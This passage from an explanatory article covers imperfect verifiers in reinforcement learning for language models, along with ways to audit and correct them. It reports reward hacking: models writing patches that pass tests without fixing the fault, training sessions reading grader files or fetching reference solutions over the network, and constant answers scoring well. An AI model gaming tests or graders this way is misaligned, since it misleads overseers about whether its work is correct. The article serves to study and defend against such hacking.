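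Ray also tested existing open-source tools. An answer checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as final. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires a marked answer, and somebody has to declare whether it does. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full test, while math-verify could read 90. A third tool, which compares tool calls with a schema, accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test didn't measure whether it can tell faulty calls from correct ones.

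Another simple test is to submit answers from a program that does not try to solve the task. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of tasks about diagnosing failed training runs. A program that only looked for keywords scored a perfect 1.000, because information attached to the prompts gave away the answers. After they removed the leak, the same program scored 0.296. That is still close to the 0.31 that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored on the harder tasks, so either the model had learned little about the subject or keywords still earned substantial partial credit.

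A constant answer can also score well without any leak. Suppose that a task is to tell valid files from invalid ones and that 93% of the files are invalid. A program that always answers "invalid" is right 93% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by scoring

(share of valid files recognised) + (share of invalid files recognised) − 1.

The constant answer now scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. This is the same quantity as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, computed from the model's answers instead of the verifier's.

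### Auditing the tests behind coding tasks

Larger programming tasks need a more expensive audit. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, a model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write changes that pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran these changes and compared their behaviour with that of the reference fix on other inputs. The results for 49 tasks were:

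| Model that wrote the changes | Tasks that accepted a change with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the fault report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The first column of results overstates the problem, because two sound fixes can behave differently on inputs that nobody specified. The figures also depend heavily on who looks for weaknesses, and the 49 tasks came from only two projects. Running the changes was still essential. Without the comparison, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only changes that passed were the correct fix.

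Some of these errors had already reached training data. Rajan checked 873 solutions from a coding model's training set, all selected because they passed their tests. On a case that the fault report described, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. A language model reviewed the differences and classified 6.9% of the solutions as wrong. A second model's review would raise that figure to as much as 10.5%, and no person checked either review.

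OpenAI's audits in 2026 mostly found the opposite mistake, tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan cites its finding that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified have such tests. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are sound. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have since repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan still found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version could be exploited.

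The two kinds of error do the most harm when they occur together. If a suite rejects every correct program and accepts 5% of wrong ones, only wrong programs can earn reward on that task, and the factor from the formula is 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05.

Tests added to block wrong changes can also reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 61.9% of them failed on the reference fix. An added test is useful only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong change fails it. Rajan's automated procedure produced tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong changes in the training data.

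### Audits repeated during training

A model in training tries far more solutions than any reviewer. General Reasoning, an AI company, therefore kept auditing its environments (sets of tasks with their own graders) while it trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 of them. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report that every one to three days they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions with four kinds of checks:

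1. Invariants that every session must satisfy. No session may have more than one final result, the environment may not accept a result after the final one, and every reward must be a finite number.
2. The share of sessions lost to technical failures.
3. Traces of suspicious actions, such as attempts to read the grader's files.
4. Unusual scores. Many sessions with exactly the same score suggest a constant answer, and the researchers reconstructed the three best solutions in each environment to see what they actually did.

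The invariants are easy to check and don't require knowing the correct answers, but they cover only the bookkeeping. An incorrect program that passes its tests still produces one final result and a finite reward, so it satisfies every invariant. The monitor for TaxiNet had a similar limitation because it had no access to the aircraft's true position.

The audits led to 305 fixes. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was revealing part of the reference answer to the model, for instance through feedback or error messages. In another environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that a constant answer would get, which was 75% of the best honest result.

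Blocking one exploit often led to another. After the team removed reference solutions from one environment's files, 24 of 66 sessions obtained them over the network. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, while the others averaged 0.05. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a fix should enforce the property that matters instead of blocking a particular exploit. For example, a grader can generate new test cases for each submission, which makes memorised answers useless.

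Technical failures also count as reward errors. If an environment crashes and returns a score of 0, the model learns from that score as though its answer had been wrong. These zeros tend to occur with particular kinds of behaviour, so they are not random noise. Stricter checks also caused errors, and some blocked honest solutions.

### Correcting for estimated error rates

When the error rates are known, the training program can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do this. The first replaces each reward r with

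(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 30% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.5 for a pass and about −0.17 for a failure. A correct answer then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0, the same rewards a perfect verifier would give. The correction divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so when that sum is close to 1, the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

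The second method needs only ρ⁻. It weights each accepted answer by ρ⁻ and each rejected answer by ρ⁻ − 1, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for wrong ones. Making wrong answers less likely has the same average effect as making correct ones more likely. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it labels correct.

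The program has to apply either correction after it compares the answers in a group. If it corrects the rewards first, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the correction, giving 1.5 and −0.17 the same advantages as 1 and 0.

Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. In the group of eight programs, the first method would give the wrong program that passes the same 1.5 as the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when experimenters made the verifier reject certain answer formats. With a real verifier, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the stored answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, the method failed even when it used the true error rates.

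### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that engineers cannot, in general, find the errors that the checker accepted from the training records alone, even if those records contain every task, answer, reward and change to the weights.

The same verifier could operate in two situations, one where every answer that passes is correct and one where some are wrong. It gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same records with the same probabilities. If an alarm based on these records goes off in 90% of the runs with accepted errors, it also goes off in 90% of the runs without any.

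Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong does not identify which ones. In the group of eight programs, three pass, and the rewards are the same whichever of the three is wrong. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on the records alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. If the correct answers and accepted errors were swapped, the records would be the same, so an adjustment that had reduced the errors would reduce the correct answers instead.

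The proof covers every possible definition of correctness, including absurd ones. A programmer who reads an accepted program and sees that it sorts a list in the wrong order is using knowledge of what the task requires, which counts as additional information in the proof. The search for suspicious actions in the Avalon-M1 audits also relied on such knowledge, but that search would not have helped with Zhang's wrong programs, which looked like honest attempts.

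Auditing an accepted answer supplies the missing information by showing whether the answer is right. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the model away from the errors they find, but first remove the part of the correction that would affect how fast the acceptance rate rises. Any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers. On the digit task, this raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Partial audits suit this task because one shortcut accounts for the accepted errors, and catching it a few times discourages it everywhere. The varied mistakes in Zhang's work would probably require more audits.

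In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of audits. They start with the groups with the fewest passing answers, because a wrong answer that passes gets the largest advantage there. In a group of eight, its advantage is 0.875 if it is the only answer to pass and 0.125 if seven pass.

They also changed the reward for an error that an audit catches. Suppose four of eight answers pass, but all four are wrong. If the audit lowers their rewards to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If it lowers them to −1, the advantages of the wrong answers change from +0.5 to −0.5, and the model learns to avoid them.

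Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model that already exploited a flaw in the tests in 24% of its answers. When their method could audit up to a third of the passing answers, it cut exploitation to almost nothing within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty, left exploitation at 36–52% and used about twice as many audits.

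These results depend on the stronger check being right. Zhang's extra tests often rejected acceptable programs, and an audit that relied on them would have given those programs a reward of −1.
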